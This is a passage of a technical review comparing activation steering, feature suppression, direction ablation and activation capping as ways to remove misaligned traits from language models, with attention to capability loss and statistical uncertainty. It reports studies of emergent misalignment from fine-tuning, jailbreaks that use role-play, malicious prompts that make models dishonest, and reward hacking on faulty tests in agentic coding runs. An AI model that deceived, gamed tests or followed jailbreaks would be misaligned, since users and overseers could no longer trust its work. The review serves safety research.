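The average is more convincing than the individual results. Only 14 of the 56 conditions have a confidence interval that supports a fall, and the other 42 intervals include zero. Those 42 results are weak evidence that the settings were harmless, because a test of 64 questions can miss a fall of 10 points, which is only six or seven more wrong answers. If steering turned 15% of the answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, the score would fall by 10 points, but the interval would extend almost 11 points either side and still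 include zero.

The results could also overstate the loss. Bowyer and colleagues show that intervals from resampling tend to be too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, so a few of the 14 may be false alarms. The 56 conditions also all use the same 64 problems, so they are not independent. If steering happens to hurt performance on those problems more than on most, the average loss will be too high. The best estimate is a loss of around 10 points, but testing on the full set of GSM8K problems could change it by several points.

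Perplexity on a fixed set of Wikipedia articles rose mildly, by 6.63% on average. The increase closely followed steering strength, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between relative strength and the logarithm of perplexity, where 1 would mean that a stronger edit always raised perplexity more. The correlation for the loss on GSM8K was 0.57. Perplexity is a smoother measure of an edit's strength because it was computed over 32,768 tokens per model, but the more serious loss was in mathematics.

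Steering can also help less on questions that differ from the original ones. Raj built sycophancy directions from one domain, either politics or research on language technology, and tested them on the other. In the nine conditions with a clear effect in their own domain, a median of 46.5% of the effect carried over. No evidence suggests that the loss of capability also shrinks.

### What happened in open-ended answers

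All the behavior scores so far come from choices between two answers. Raj also had the models write freely in response to 24 prompts for each of three behaviors, using the settings from the 3-point budget. A judge model rated the behavior from 0 to 4 without knowing which answers came from steered models.

| Behavior | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
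| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering away from sycophancy worked, but steering away from hallucination slightly raised the hallucination score, by 0.2, instead of lowering it. With so few prompts and no comparison between the judge and human raters, this is weak evidence of harm. The same kind of steering had looked successful on two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where seven of eight conditions moved in the intended direction.

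Raj raised the token limit to 4,096 and reran every response that had reached 2,056 tokens, but 12 of the 288 groups of matched answers still contained an unfinished one. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, which failed to finish seven of 24 answers when steering reduced refusal and five of 24 when steering increased hallucination. All of these settings had stayed within the 3-point budget on the selection questions.

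Raj removed the 12 groups before judging, so the scores in the table cover only prompts for which all three versions finished. This keeps the comparison between conditions fair but hides a failure rate as high as 29%. Neither of the two affected conditions involved steering away from a misaligned trait, and steering down sycophancy and hallucination produced no endless answers.

A low sycophancy score can conceal a reluctance to agree with anything, including plainly true statements. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) gives examples of this from a model steered against agreement at the strength its experimenters had selected. Given the statement "2+2=4", the model replied that it could not "disagree or disagree with a mathematical statement". A test set for sycophancy should therefore include cases where the user's statement is correct.

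### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting is the natural baseline for steering because telling a model not to flatter requires no access to its activations. Three studies compare prompting with steering, and in all three prompting gave the better balance between the intended effect and side effects.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (another version of *What Can We Actually Steer?*), Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, from pirate talk to deception. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance to the question was 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models they prompted. On misalignment traits, steering produced the trait about as strongly as prompting did (71.3 against 69.4).

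Bas and Novak steered toward every behavior, always at layer 15, so their figures provide little evidence about careful steering away from a trait. They tried coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that the trait peaked at low to moderate strengths, while coherence dropped toward zero at large ones. But the score of 49.3 is an aggregate over all trials, and they don't report a tuned strength for it. If the average includes the largest coefficients, it would be low even if a weaker setting had worked well.

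*Mind the Performance Gap* has a similar limitation. It tested an automatic steering tool only at the vendor's default strength, and again steered toward the behaviors. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy on 171 MMLU questions was 86.9% with prompting and 73.4% with steering. Coherence was 4.94 out of 5 with prompting and 3.89 with steering. Steering produced more of the requested behavior, scoring 3.57 against 3.11 for prompting. A weaker setting might have kept some of that advantage with less loss of accuracy and coherence, but the study did not test one.

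*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison because it covers whole trade-off curves. It tests 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and combines eleven side effects into one score. No activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than the prompting baseline without a larger combined loss. One learned method did have a stronger effect than prompting, so steering can still be useful to someone who needs that and accepts the larger loss.

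The simple difference of means did poorly. The next table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter model, with each method at the strength that gave its best overall score. The scales run from 0 to 2, and the changes are relative to the unsteered model. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method and language | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
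| Prompting, English | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference of means, English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Prompting, other languages | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Difference of means, other languages | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The steering strength, chosen on English prompts, had the same effect in the other languages but reduced capability more than twice as much. A strength that stays within the limit in one language may therefore exceed it in another.

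Yang and colleagues also steered toward concepts, most of them harmless. None of the three studies shows whether a good prompt beats tuned steering at removing a misaligned trait. Prompting may work less well when a prompt causes the misbehavior, as in the experiments by Herbster and colleagues, who used steering to counter malicious system prompts. It may also work less well in a model that misbehaves because of fine-tuning, although that would need testing case by case. A study of steering away from a trait should still include a prompt that asks for the good behavior, since running one takes little effort.

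### Costs on an applied task

General benchmarks can miss the losses that matter to a particular user. *Persona Matters* tested for such losses in education, using short-answer questions for pupils in grades 8 to 10. The researchers steered three models with seven persona vectors in both directions, and a separate judge model graded the answers from 0 to 1. They used a steering coefficient of 2.0 throughout, without tuning it.

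Qwen3-4B gave worse answers in all seven cases when steered away from the named trait. Steering away from hallucination and toward factual answers was among the most damaging. Steering toward humor lowered the model's average score by 0.42. The failures included invented evidence and contradictions as well as changes of tone.

Steering lowered scores most on essay-like questions. For Qwen3-4B steered toward the traits, the average change in score was 0.261 on English questions and 0.070 on science questions. The ratio was larger for Qwen3-32B, at 0.105 to 0.010, though none of that model's overall effects was statistically significant. A benchmark of short factual questions would therefore understate the loss for someone who wants help with literary analysis.

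Steering also changed how the models graded other answers. The Qwen models' scores moved by at most 0.03. Steering gpt-oss-20b away from evil raised its scores by 0.233 on average, from 0.525, and steering it away from hallucination lowered them by 0.101. Both changes would have altered pupils' marks, even though steering a model away from these traits sounds like an improvement to its character.

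The differences between models are harder to interpret. The researchers added the vectors without rescaling them, so a coefficient of 2.0 may have changed Qwen3-32B's activations proportionally much less than Qwen3-4B's. Qwen3-32B might have broken down in the same way at a higher coefficient, and Qwen3-4B might have kept its answer quality at a lower one.

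## Suppressing or ablating misalignment features in a fine-tuned model

Most of the losses described so far come from steering models that already worked properly. Fine-tuning that misaligns a model can also damage its coherence before anyone steers it, which makes the losses caused by steering harder to define. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied this case in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each dataset produced emergent misalignment, which they then tried to suppress by steering.

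### Sparse autoencoder features

Wang and colleagues took their directions from a sparse autoencoder instead of a difference of means. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items in a very large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction called a feature (or latent), and each a measures how active that feature is on the current token. Training forces nearly all the a's to be zero. The GPT-4o autoencoder has 2.1 million features, of which only 64 are active on any one token. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, so they work out what each one represents after training, mainly by reading the texts that activate it most.

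### OpenAI's procedure

Wang and colleagues chose features and strengths in four steps.

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 open-ended prompts, such as a request for ways to make money quickly. They ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had raised their average activity and kept the top 1,000.

2. They added each of these features to the original GPT-4o at a relative strength of 0.4, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.

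3. For each of the 40, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 and took the strongest one that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The ten features that caused the most misalignment at these strengths made the final list.

4. To suppress misalignment, they subtracted each of the ten from the fine-tuned models. They searched the same range and again took the strongest setting within the 10% limit.

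The feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other features represent sarcasm.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) found that subtracting the toxic persona feature reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models by very different amounts. The subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. Wang and colleagues plot the results as curves and give no percentages in the text, so more exact comparisons require reading values off a graph.

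### What the 10% limit hides

Like Raj's budget, the 10% limit fixes the acceptable loss, so it yields only one point on the trade-off curve. Suppose subtracting one feature removes 80% of the misalignment at 1% incoherence and 85% at 10%, while subtracting another removes none until incoherence reaches 8% and then also removes 85% at 10%. Both features get the same result under the limit, even though the first removes nearly as much misalignment at only 1% incoherence. The published curves plot misalignment against steering strength and stop at the limit, so readers can't tell how much incoherence each step added.

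The grader sorts unusable answers into four groups: garbled, off-topic, refused, and satirical or absurd. Only the first two count toward the 10% incoherence limit. Wang and colleagues replace answers from all four groups with new samples before calculating the misalignment score, which prevents broken text from being scored as safe. Under these rules, however, a steered model could refuse a third of harmless questions without breaching the limit or changing its misalignment score.

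The limit on incoherence would not catch a loss of accuracy or of some legitimate uses of the features. In chat data, the three main sarcasm features are most active when a user asks for a sarcastic assistant, so subtracting them might make the model worse at sarcasm when someone wants it. Subtracting the toxic persona feature might likewise weaken the dialogue the model writes for villains.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examined the 1,000 features whose activity fine-tuning had lowered most. Adding these features back tests whether fine-tuning had weakened something protective. The feature with the largest drop is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and it appears to represent the model's default assistant character. Adding it back at a relative strength of 0.4 brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1%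 in every misaligned model.

Every other feature that re-aligned the models also made them less coherent, so this result is an exception even among the features chosen for the purpose. Steering toward this feature may still push the model toward plain advice, which would be welcome in most chats but not when a user asks for a poem. When GPT-5 compared steered answers, it described those steered toward the feature as clear, neutral and practical, and those steered away from it as creative and whimsical.

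The first search would probably have missed many of these protective features even if it had included features whose activity fell. It selected features by their ability to cause misalignment, and many of the features that best remove misalignment have little ability to cause it.

### Replication on four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each model separately on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and computer security, which gave 12 misaligned models. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on harmless answers from the same domains. Each model answered each of eight questions 30 times, and a judge scored the 240 answers using Betley and colleagues' protocol. Answers with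 a coherence score below 50 counted as incoherent.

Some of the largest reductions in misalignment came from adding features that fine-tuning had weakened. In the models trained on medical answers, a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut Llama's misalignment from 22.92% to 1.67%, and a feature for safety and consent warnings cut Qwen's from 20.74% to 2.50%. A feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut Gemma 2's from 27.50% to 1.25%. Vetter and colleagues don't give the incoherence rate for these three settings, but they state that neither adding nor subtracting features reduced incoherence.

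Their appendix gives both rates for the features they subtracted. The table below shows, for each model, the subtracted feature that left the least misalignment, averaged over the three domains. Figures are percentages of answers, and "benign" is the model fine-tuned on harmless answers.

| Model and domain | Misaligned, before and after steering | Incoherent, before and after steering | Incoherent, benign |
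|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, medical | 35.0 → 4.2 | 5.4 → 7.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3, legal | 25.4 → 8.8 | 7.1 → 8.8 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3, security | 27.1 → 7.1 | 3.8 → 10.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 27.5 → 0.4 | 7.1 → 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 2, legal | 16.7 → 0.4 | 12.9 → 13.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 2, security | 18.8 → 0.8 | 15.4 → 13.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama, medical | 22.9 → 2.9 | 7.5 → 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Llama, legal | 23.8 → 2.1 | 11.3 → 8.8 | 0.8 |
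| Llama, security | 27.1 → 8.3 | 17.9 → 22.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen, medical | 25.4 → 4.2 | 16.3 → 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen, legal | 21.3 → 5.0 | 7.9 → 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Qwen, security | 26.7 → 11.7 | 17.9 → 7.5 | 7.5 |

Incoherence fell in six of the 12 models and rose in the other six. Average incoherence changed little, from 10.9% to 9.7%, while average misalignment fell from 24.8% to 4.7%. The share of answers that were neither misaligned nor incoherent therefore rose from about 64% to 86%, compared with 97% for the benign models.

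With 240 answers per setting, most of the individual changes in incoherence are too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest are the rise in Gemma 3's security model and the two large falls in Qwen. One of those falls is doubtful, because the main text puts the Qwen medical model's incoherence before steering at 8.15%, about half the figure in the appendix. (The two sources also disagree about its misalignment, at 20.74% and 25.42%.)

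The results probably slightly overstate how much the edits reduce misalignment. Vetter and colleagues tried several strengths and reported the one with the least misalignment that their incoherence rule allowed. Unlike Raj, they didn't retest it on new questions. Choosing the best feature for the table adds to the bias. They give strengths in raw units, from −0.5 to −3 for Llama and from −3,500 to −5,500 for Gemma 3, so it's unclear whether the edits were similar in size relative to the activations.

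Other features did more harm for less benefit. In Gemma 3's security model, subtracting any of the nine features tested raised incoherence from 3.75% to between 6.67% and 13.75%. Four of the nine ended at exactly 10.00%, as one would expect from a rule that allows stronger steering until incoherence reaches a limit. A feature for advice about infidelity did worst. In the legal model, subtracting it doubled incoherence to 14.58% and raised misalignment to 30.83%. Evidently, disturbing the model's activations was not enough to remove misalignment, and the choice of feature mattered.

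It is hard to know in advance which feature to suppress. A feature's rank by change in activity did not predict how well it worked for steering, and suppressing some features that strongly caused misalignment in a healthy model did little to remove it from a misaligned one. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when the feature matches the particular mechanism behind a model's misalignment.

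### Which model to use as the baseline

After steering, 5.8% of the answers from Gemma 2's medical model were incoherent, which is 1.3 points lower than the misaligned model before steering but 4.2 points higher than the benign model. For Llama's security model, the rate after steering was 5 points higher than the misaligned model's and nearly 21 points higher than the benign model's. The two comparisons differ because fine-tuning on harmful answers had already made all 12 models less coherent than their benign counterparts.

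Each baseline answers a different question:

- The misaligned model shows what steering adds or removes. It is the right comparison for someone who has to use that model and is deciding whether to steer it.

- The original model, before any fine-tuning, shows how far the steered model is from a full repair. It matters to a developer who could go back to the original or fine-tune again on good data.

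- A model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain separates the effect of harmful answers from the effect of fine-tuning in general. It can differ from the original model, since ordinary fine-tuning may also change how a model writes.

The "aligned" models in Vetter and colleagues' study are of the third kind, so their figures can't show the total loss from the original models.

Measures other than incoherence also need these comparisons. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces a benchmark that measures capability, coherence and refusal before and after fine-tuning, with benign controls, because a misalignment score can fail to distinguish misbehavior from lost capability. Repeating these measurements after steering would show which losses came from fine-tuning and which came from steering.

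A fixed limit on incoherence also works differently for a damaged model, which may exceed it before any steering. Half of the 12 misaligned models started above 10%, according to the appendix figures. Vetter and colleagues therefore accepted settings that kept incoherence close to its starting level, which limited Gemma 3's security model to 10.0% but allowed Llama's to reach 22.9%. Defining the limit as a change from a named baseline would treat all the models alike, though it would still accept a badly damaged model as long as steering didn't make it much worse.

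Steering can also push a trait past its original level. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then steered it toward honesty in two ways, using a direction taken from the model before this fine-tuning. Misalignment fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%, still far above the original rate, while honesty rose to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original score.

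### Subtracting a feature and ablating a direction

OpenAI's experiments and the replication on open models use additive steering, which changes the activation at every token by the same amount, even though a sparse feature is inactive on most tokens. Two other edits depend on the activation at each token. One sets the feature's activity to zero, which removes only what the autoencoder attributes to that feature and changes nothing at tokens where the feature is inactive. The other ablates the feature's direction by removing the activation's whole component along it.

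Ablating a feature's direction differs from setting its activity to zero because feature directions overlap. Wang and colleagues found that the directions of their ten features are more similar to one another than those of random features. Ablating the direction of one sarcasm feature would therefore also remove part of the others, whereas setting its activity to zero would not.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes a direction to ablate without an autoencoder, by taking a difference of means over responses to 50 prompts. Since such a direction may also carry content or style, ablating it could remove useful information along with the misalignment. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues made many different misaligned models more aligned in 2025 by ablating a direction of this type.

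Nadaf found that ablating a set of persona directions while a misaligned Qwen2.5-14B model wrote its answers removed 36.0% of its misalignment (95% confidence interval 16.6% to 51.9%). Ablating the same number of random directions changed almost nothing (−1.6%). The remaining misalignment may have reached the output by routes that the ablation didn't touch, or ablation during generation may be a weak intervention. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

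There is much less evidence on whether this ablation harms capability or coherence. Nadaf's own comparison of interventions lists its side effects as "none reported", and published benchmark scores for a model with a misalignment direction ablated at inference are hard to find. The ablation might still weaken ordinary helpfulness, because the directions Nadaf removed overlap substantially with the one for the model's default assistant character (a mean cosine of 0.565). Running IFEval and a judged comparison on everyday requests before and after the ablation would test for that.

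## Capping activations and correcting only some tokens

Additive steering also changes the activations of the many tokens where the trait was already absent. If those unnecessary edits cause much of the damage, a rule that leaves most tokens alone should reduce the trait with less damage. Lu and colleagues tested activation capping and found no clear loss on four benchmarks. Herbster and colleagues compared additive steering directly with two selective rules, and in one experiment one of those rules did at least as much damage as additive steering.

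### The Assistant Axis and its floor

Lu and colleagues wanted to keep models in their default assistant character, because a model that has slipped into another character is more likely to help with harmful requests. They had models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, with five system prompts per role. A judge model removed the answers that didn't play the role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, averaged again over all the roles that the model fully played, and subtracted the result from the average activation of the default assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A high component along this axis means the model is behaving as its usual assistant.

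The axis measures distance from the assistant, which is only loosely related to malice. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. Holding a model near the assistant end may therefore suppress harmless characters along with harmful ones.

With a floor of 5, capping raises a component of 2 to 5 and leaves a component of 7 unchanged. Lu and colleagues had to apply the rule at several neighboring layers at once to get a useful effect, and they applied it at every token.

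To set the floor, they measured components along the axis in 912,000 samples of default and role-played answers, then tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. They describe the 1st percentile as stricter than the 25th, so the percentiles appear to be counted down from the assistant end. They also tried layer bands of different widths and depths. The best were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

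The chosen floor is close to the default assistant's average component. If the assistant's answers are spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the floor, and the rule edits them. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship program supported the research, describes capping as a light touch that leaves most behavior alone. That could still be true if the edits to ordinary tokens are small, since a token just below the floor moves only slightly. Measuring the share of ordinary tokens below the floor and the average distance they move would show whether it is.

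### Results on jailbreaks and benchmarks

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each one told the model to play a character likely to help with a harmful request. A judge model labeled the answers, and its labels matched a person's on 91.6% of 200 samples.

They measured capability with IFEval (541 items), 1,400 questions from MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 1,000 from GSM8K and the 171 questions of EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's softer skills.

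They report that harmful responses fell by nearly 60% without a loss of performance. They show the individual scores in a chart, and *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives some of them as numbers.

| Test | Model | Unsteered | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | Qwen 3 32B | 83% | 41% |
| Harmful responses | Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% |
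| GSM8K | Qwen 3 32B | 81% | 83% |
| EQ-Bench | Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 84.1% |

These reductions in harmful responses are close to 50%, which matches Anthropic's figure, so 50% is safer to quote than the higher number. Capped models still gave harmful answers to at least a third of the jailbreaks. Without a jailbreak, the models Lu and colleagues studied answered the same kinds of questions harmfully 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

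### How small a loss the tests could detect

Suppose capping turned 5% of the 541 IFEval items from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, leaving the score unchanged. Miller's formula for two models answering the same questions then gives:

standard error = √(0.10 / 541) ≈ 0.0136, or 1.36 percentage points

95% margin = 1.96 × 1.36 ≈ 2.7 percentage points

A measured change of zero would therefore be compatible with a true loss of up to 2.7 points. A true loss of 2.7 points would be statistically significant in only about half of tests this size.

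The margin depends on how many answers change, which a reader can't work out from two overall scores. This table gives the margin in percentage points for three rates of change, assuming as many gains as losses.

| Test | 5% of answers change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, 541 items | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K, 1,000 items | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| MMLU Pro, 1,400 items | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

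Without the question-by-question results, a reader has to treat the two runs as independent, which widens the margin of error to about 4.8 points at 80% accuracy on 541 items. That formula assumes each answer is either right or wrong, so it doesn't apply to EQ-Bench, which gives partial credit. But EQ-Bench is probably the least precise of the four benchmarks because it has only 171 items.

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) illustrates this uncertainty. It measured the side effects of a small edit to Gemma models on tests of 500 questions, treating the edited and unedited runs as independent. Every confidence interval included zero, but the intervals extended between 3.5 and 6.2 points on either side of the measured change. One model's score fell 3.4 points on yes-or-no questions, with an interval from −8.4 to +1.6. The paper reports no measurable shift but limited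 precision. That wording would fit the capping results better than Anthropic's claim that capping fully preserves capabilities.

The software used to run a model can also produce differences of this size. In a follow-up experiment, Lu and colleagues switched to vLLM, which is faster, and consistently got benchmark results 2% to 3% worse than with their original software. They warn that this made capping look more harmful in that experiment. For a fair comparison, the steered and unsteered models have to run on the same software.

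### Settings chosen on the reported data

Lu and colleagues chose the floor and the layers using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks on which they report results. They plotted each setting's reduction in harmful responses against its combined change on the four benchmarks, then picked one that balanced the two well. Some of that setting's apparent success may therefore be luck.

If ten settings left true IFEval accuracy unchanged and each measurement had an independent error of 1.36 points, the best of the ten would appear to improve accuracy by about 2 points on average. Real settings are tested on the same questions, so their errors are not independent and the apparent gain would be smaller. It could still help explain why some capped models scored slightly above the unsteered ones. Raj did retest on new questions and found that only 37.5% of the settings chosen under a 1-point budget stayed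 within it.

Lu and colleagues added to the problem by summing the percentage changes for Llama, so a 2% gain on EQ-Bench could cancel a 2% loss on MMLU Pro, even though the gain would be measured on far fewer questions. Raj avoids this by judging each setting by its worst benchmark.

Lu and colleagues also tested the chosen settings outside the sweep by replaying conversations in which a model had behaved badly. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's belief in a hidden theory of AI consciousness. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped models responded more cautiously and suggested contact with other people. These cases support the claim that capping reduces harm, but they don't measure its effect on ordinary tasks.

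### Role-play, creative writing and long tasks

The four benchmarks don't test whether a capped model can still write fiction or play a character well. Some loss is likely, because the poet, the bard and the trickster all lie far from the assistant on the axis, and requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that sparse autoencoder features which switch a model between assistant and role-play also shift its activations along a similar axis. A floor on that axis would therefore work against some of the changes that role-play needs.

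In one replayed conversation, a jailbreak told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information. The capped model still accepted the role, but refused the unethical requests or redirected them to legal alternatives. That is the intended result for a jailbreak, but it also suggests a possible loss, since a novelist who wanted a convincing criminal might find the same model useless. A judged comparison on harmless fiction and role-play requests would measure this loss, provided the judge rewards staying in character. It should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, since adding the axis at every token slightly raised the refusal rate in some models.

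The tests also included no models trained in extended reasoning (Lu and colleagues turned off Qwen's thinking mode) and no mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

Long agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, are a harder test because small errors can accumulate. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried capping on such tasks in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They studied reward hacking, in which a model meets the criteria for success without doing the task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with deliberately faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. Their data came from 103 recorded runs, which lasted up to 120 turns and averaged about 80,000 tokens.

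Meek and colleagues built their direction by taking the difference between two others, one for reasoning that commits to a hack and one for reasoning that declines to. Those two had a cosine similarity of 0.35, perhaps because both kinds of reasoning tend to come just before the model finishes its turn. Subtracting cancels the shared part, which should make a cap less likely to interfere with finishing tasks in general. They then capped the activations' component along this direction at one layer, on reasoning tokens only.

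They report that reward hacking fell significantly without correspondingly significant costs to coherence or capability. This is encouraging for long tasks, although a smaller loss is still possible. The direction they used targets one specific behavior, so the result provides little evidence about how using the much broader Assistant Axis would affect an agent's work.

### Two rules that edit only tokens below a boundary

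In their benchmark tests, Lu and colleagues compared capping with no edit. Herbster and colleagues ran both selective editing and uniform steering on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to test whether selective editing harms capability and coherence less.

They used malicious system prompts to make the models dishonest about their own mistakes or dismissive of people in distress. For each trait, they took 50 prompts with both good and bad answers, and trained a simple classifier to separate the average activations of the two kinds of answer. The classifier supplies a direction v and a boundary m along it. Tokens with a component ρ above m count as well behaved, and both selective rules leave them alone. For a token below the boundary, the rules are:

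Target rule: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

Mirror rule: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

The target rule moves every such token to the same value s, the average for good answers plus α standard deviations. The mirror rule reflects the token across the boundary when α is 1 and pushes it further when α is larger. The next table compares both rules with a floor and with uniform steering. Its numbers are invented, with the boundary and floor at 5, the target at 9, and a uniform addition of 3.

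| Starting component | Floor | Target rule | Mirror rule, α = 1 | Uniform steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 4.8 | 5 | 9 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 10 |

The selective rules differ most for the token at 4.8. The mirror rule barely moves it, while the target rule moves it more than uniform steering does.

### Trait recovery and capability

Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength that best restored the good trait while keeping at least 90% of the coherence measured under a well-behaved prompt. They tested honesty on 112 scenarios and compassion on 40 prompts. Each cell below gives the trait score and then the coherence score, both out of 100, and higher trait scores are better in this table.

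| Model and trait | Good prompt, unsteered | Malicious prompt, unsteered | Uniform | Target rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 93, 95 | 24, 94 | 75, 89 | 77, 87 | 62, 89 |
| Llama, compassion | 81, 94 | 25, 88 | 78, 87 | 75, 91 | 71, 95 |
| Qwen, honesty | 94, 95 | 31, 94 | 80, 93 | 66, 92 | 54, 93 |
| Qwen, compassion | 83, 95 | 20, 91 | 71, 95 | 77, 95 | 78, 95 |

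All the methods restored much of the lost trait, and coherence stayed fairly high. The methods differed more clearly on the benchmarks, which were not used to choose the settings. Llama's MMLU accuracy without steering was 82.2%.

| Trait restored in Llama | Uniform | Target rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | about 69% | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Compassion | about 75% | 78.3% | 82.1% |

The pattern was similar on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. The mirror rule preserved capability best, and the target rule did well for compassion but poorly for honesty. On Qwen, both selective rules kept the MMLU score within about 2.5 points of the unsteered model's.

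Part of the mirror rule's advantage may come from correcting the trait less. On Llama, it closed 55% of the gap in honesty between the malicious and good prompts, while uniform steering closed 74%. On Qwen, the figures were 37% and 78%. Comparing whole trade-off curves would show whether weaker uniform steering could have matched the mirror rule's trait score with a similarly small loss. Uniform steering may even have been the better choice for honesty on Qwen. It restored far more honesty, and Herbster and colleagues mention a drop in Qwen's MMLU score at the chosen setting only for compassion.

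A later experiment on toxicity supports the selective rules more strongly, because the methods reached similar trait scores. On Llama, the score for avoiding toxicity rose from 19.6 to 85.0 with uniform steering, 83.1 with the target rule and 79.0 with the mirror rule. On AlpacaEval (where 50% means no loss), the target rule's win rate stayed between 44% and 51% across all strengths, and the mirror rule's between 49% and 53%. With uniform steering, the win rate was 37% at the weakest setting and 6% at the strength used for the trait score.

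However, the trait scores come from layer 26 and the win rates from layer 29, so no operating point in this comparison has both. Uniform steering might have done less damage at layer 26, but the difference between 6% and roughly 50% is still too large to dismiss.

All these capability results come from steering both the prompt and the response. In the honesty experiment, restricting uniform steering to the response raised Llama's coherence only from 89 to 91 and lowered its honesty from 75 to 38. Steering the prompt probably weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer. A model misaligned by fine-tuning has no such instruction in its prompt, so steering only the response might lose less of the benefit.

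### Why honesty steering damaged Llama

The target rule lowered Llama's MMLU score by about 16 points when it restored honesty, more than uniform steering did, because it also edited ordinary benchmark tokens that fell below the boundary.

This can happen with any boundary between two kinds of answer. The classifier learned to separate honest reports of a mistake from evasive ones. A chemistry question is neither, but its tokens still fall on one side or the other. On Qwen, the same method lowered the MMLU score by only about 0.6 points, which suggests that the problem comes from where Llama's ordinary tokens fall relative to the boundary.

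The length of the jump probably made matters worse. For honesty, the target was 36 standard deviations above the average for honest answers. That figure exaggerates the distance, because the standard deviation is based on averages over whole answers, which vary much less than single tokens. But every token below the boundary was moved all the way to the target, even if it started just below the boundary. The mirror rule moves such a token only slightly, which may be why it lost only about 3 points with the same boundary.

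Researchers could detect this fault with little effort by running a selective rule on ordinary text before using it, and measuring what share of tokens it edits and how far it moves their activations on average. If the rule edits a large share, they could lower the boundary or add neutral text to the data that sets it.

The loss also makes one of the study's results harder to interpret. Herbster and colleagues had language models play Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors lie to the other players. When they steered only the impostors toward honesty, the other players' win rate on Llama rose from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. They attribute the change to honesty because, they say, these rules cause no measurable loss of capability. But the target rule does measurably reduce Llama's capability, so some of the rise to 95% may have come from impostors playing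 worse for reasons other than honesty.

### Repetition over many turns

In a long conversation, a model's earlier answers become part of its input, so a habit that steering introduces in one turn can carry over to the next. Herbster and colleagues tested this with conversations between a steered model and an unsteered copy of it, which played the user. The honesty test had 20 conversations of five turns, and the compassion test had 40 of ten turns.

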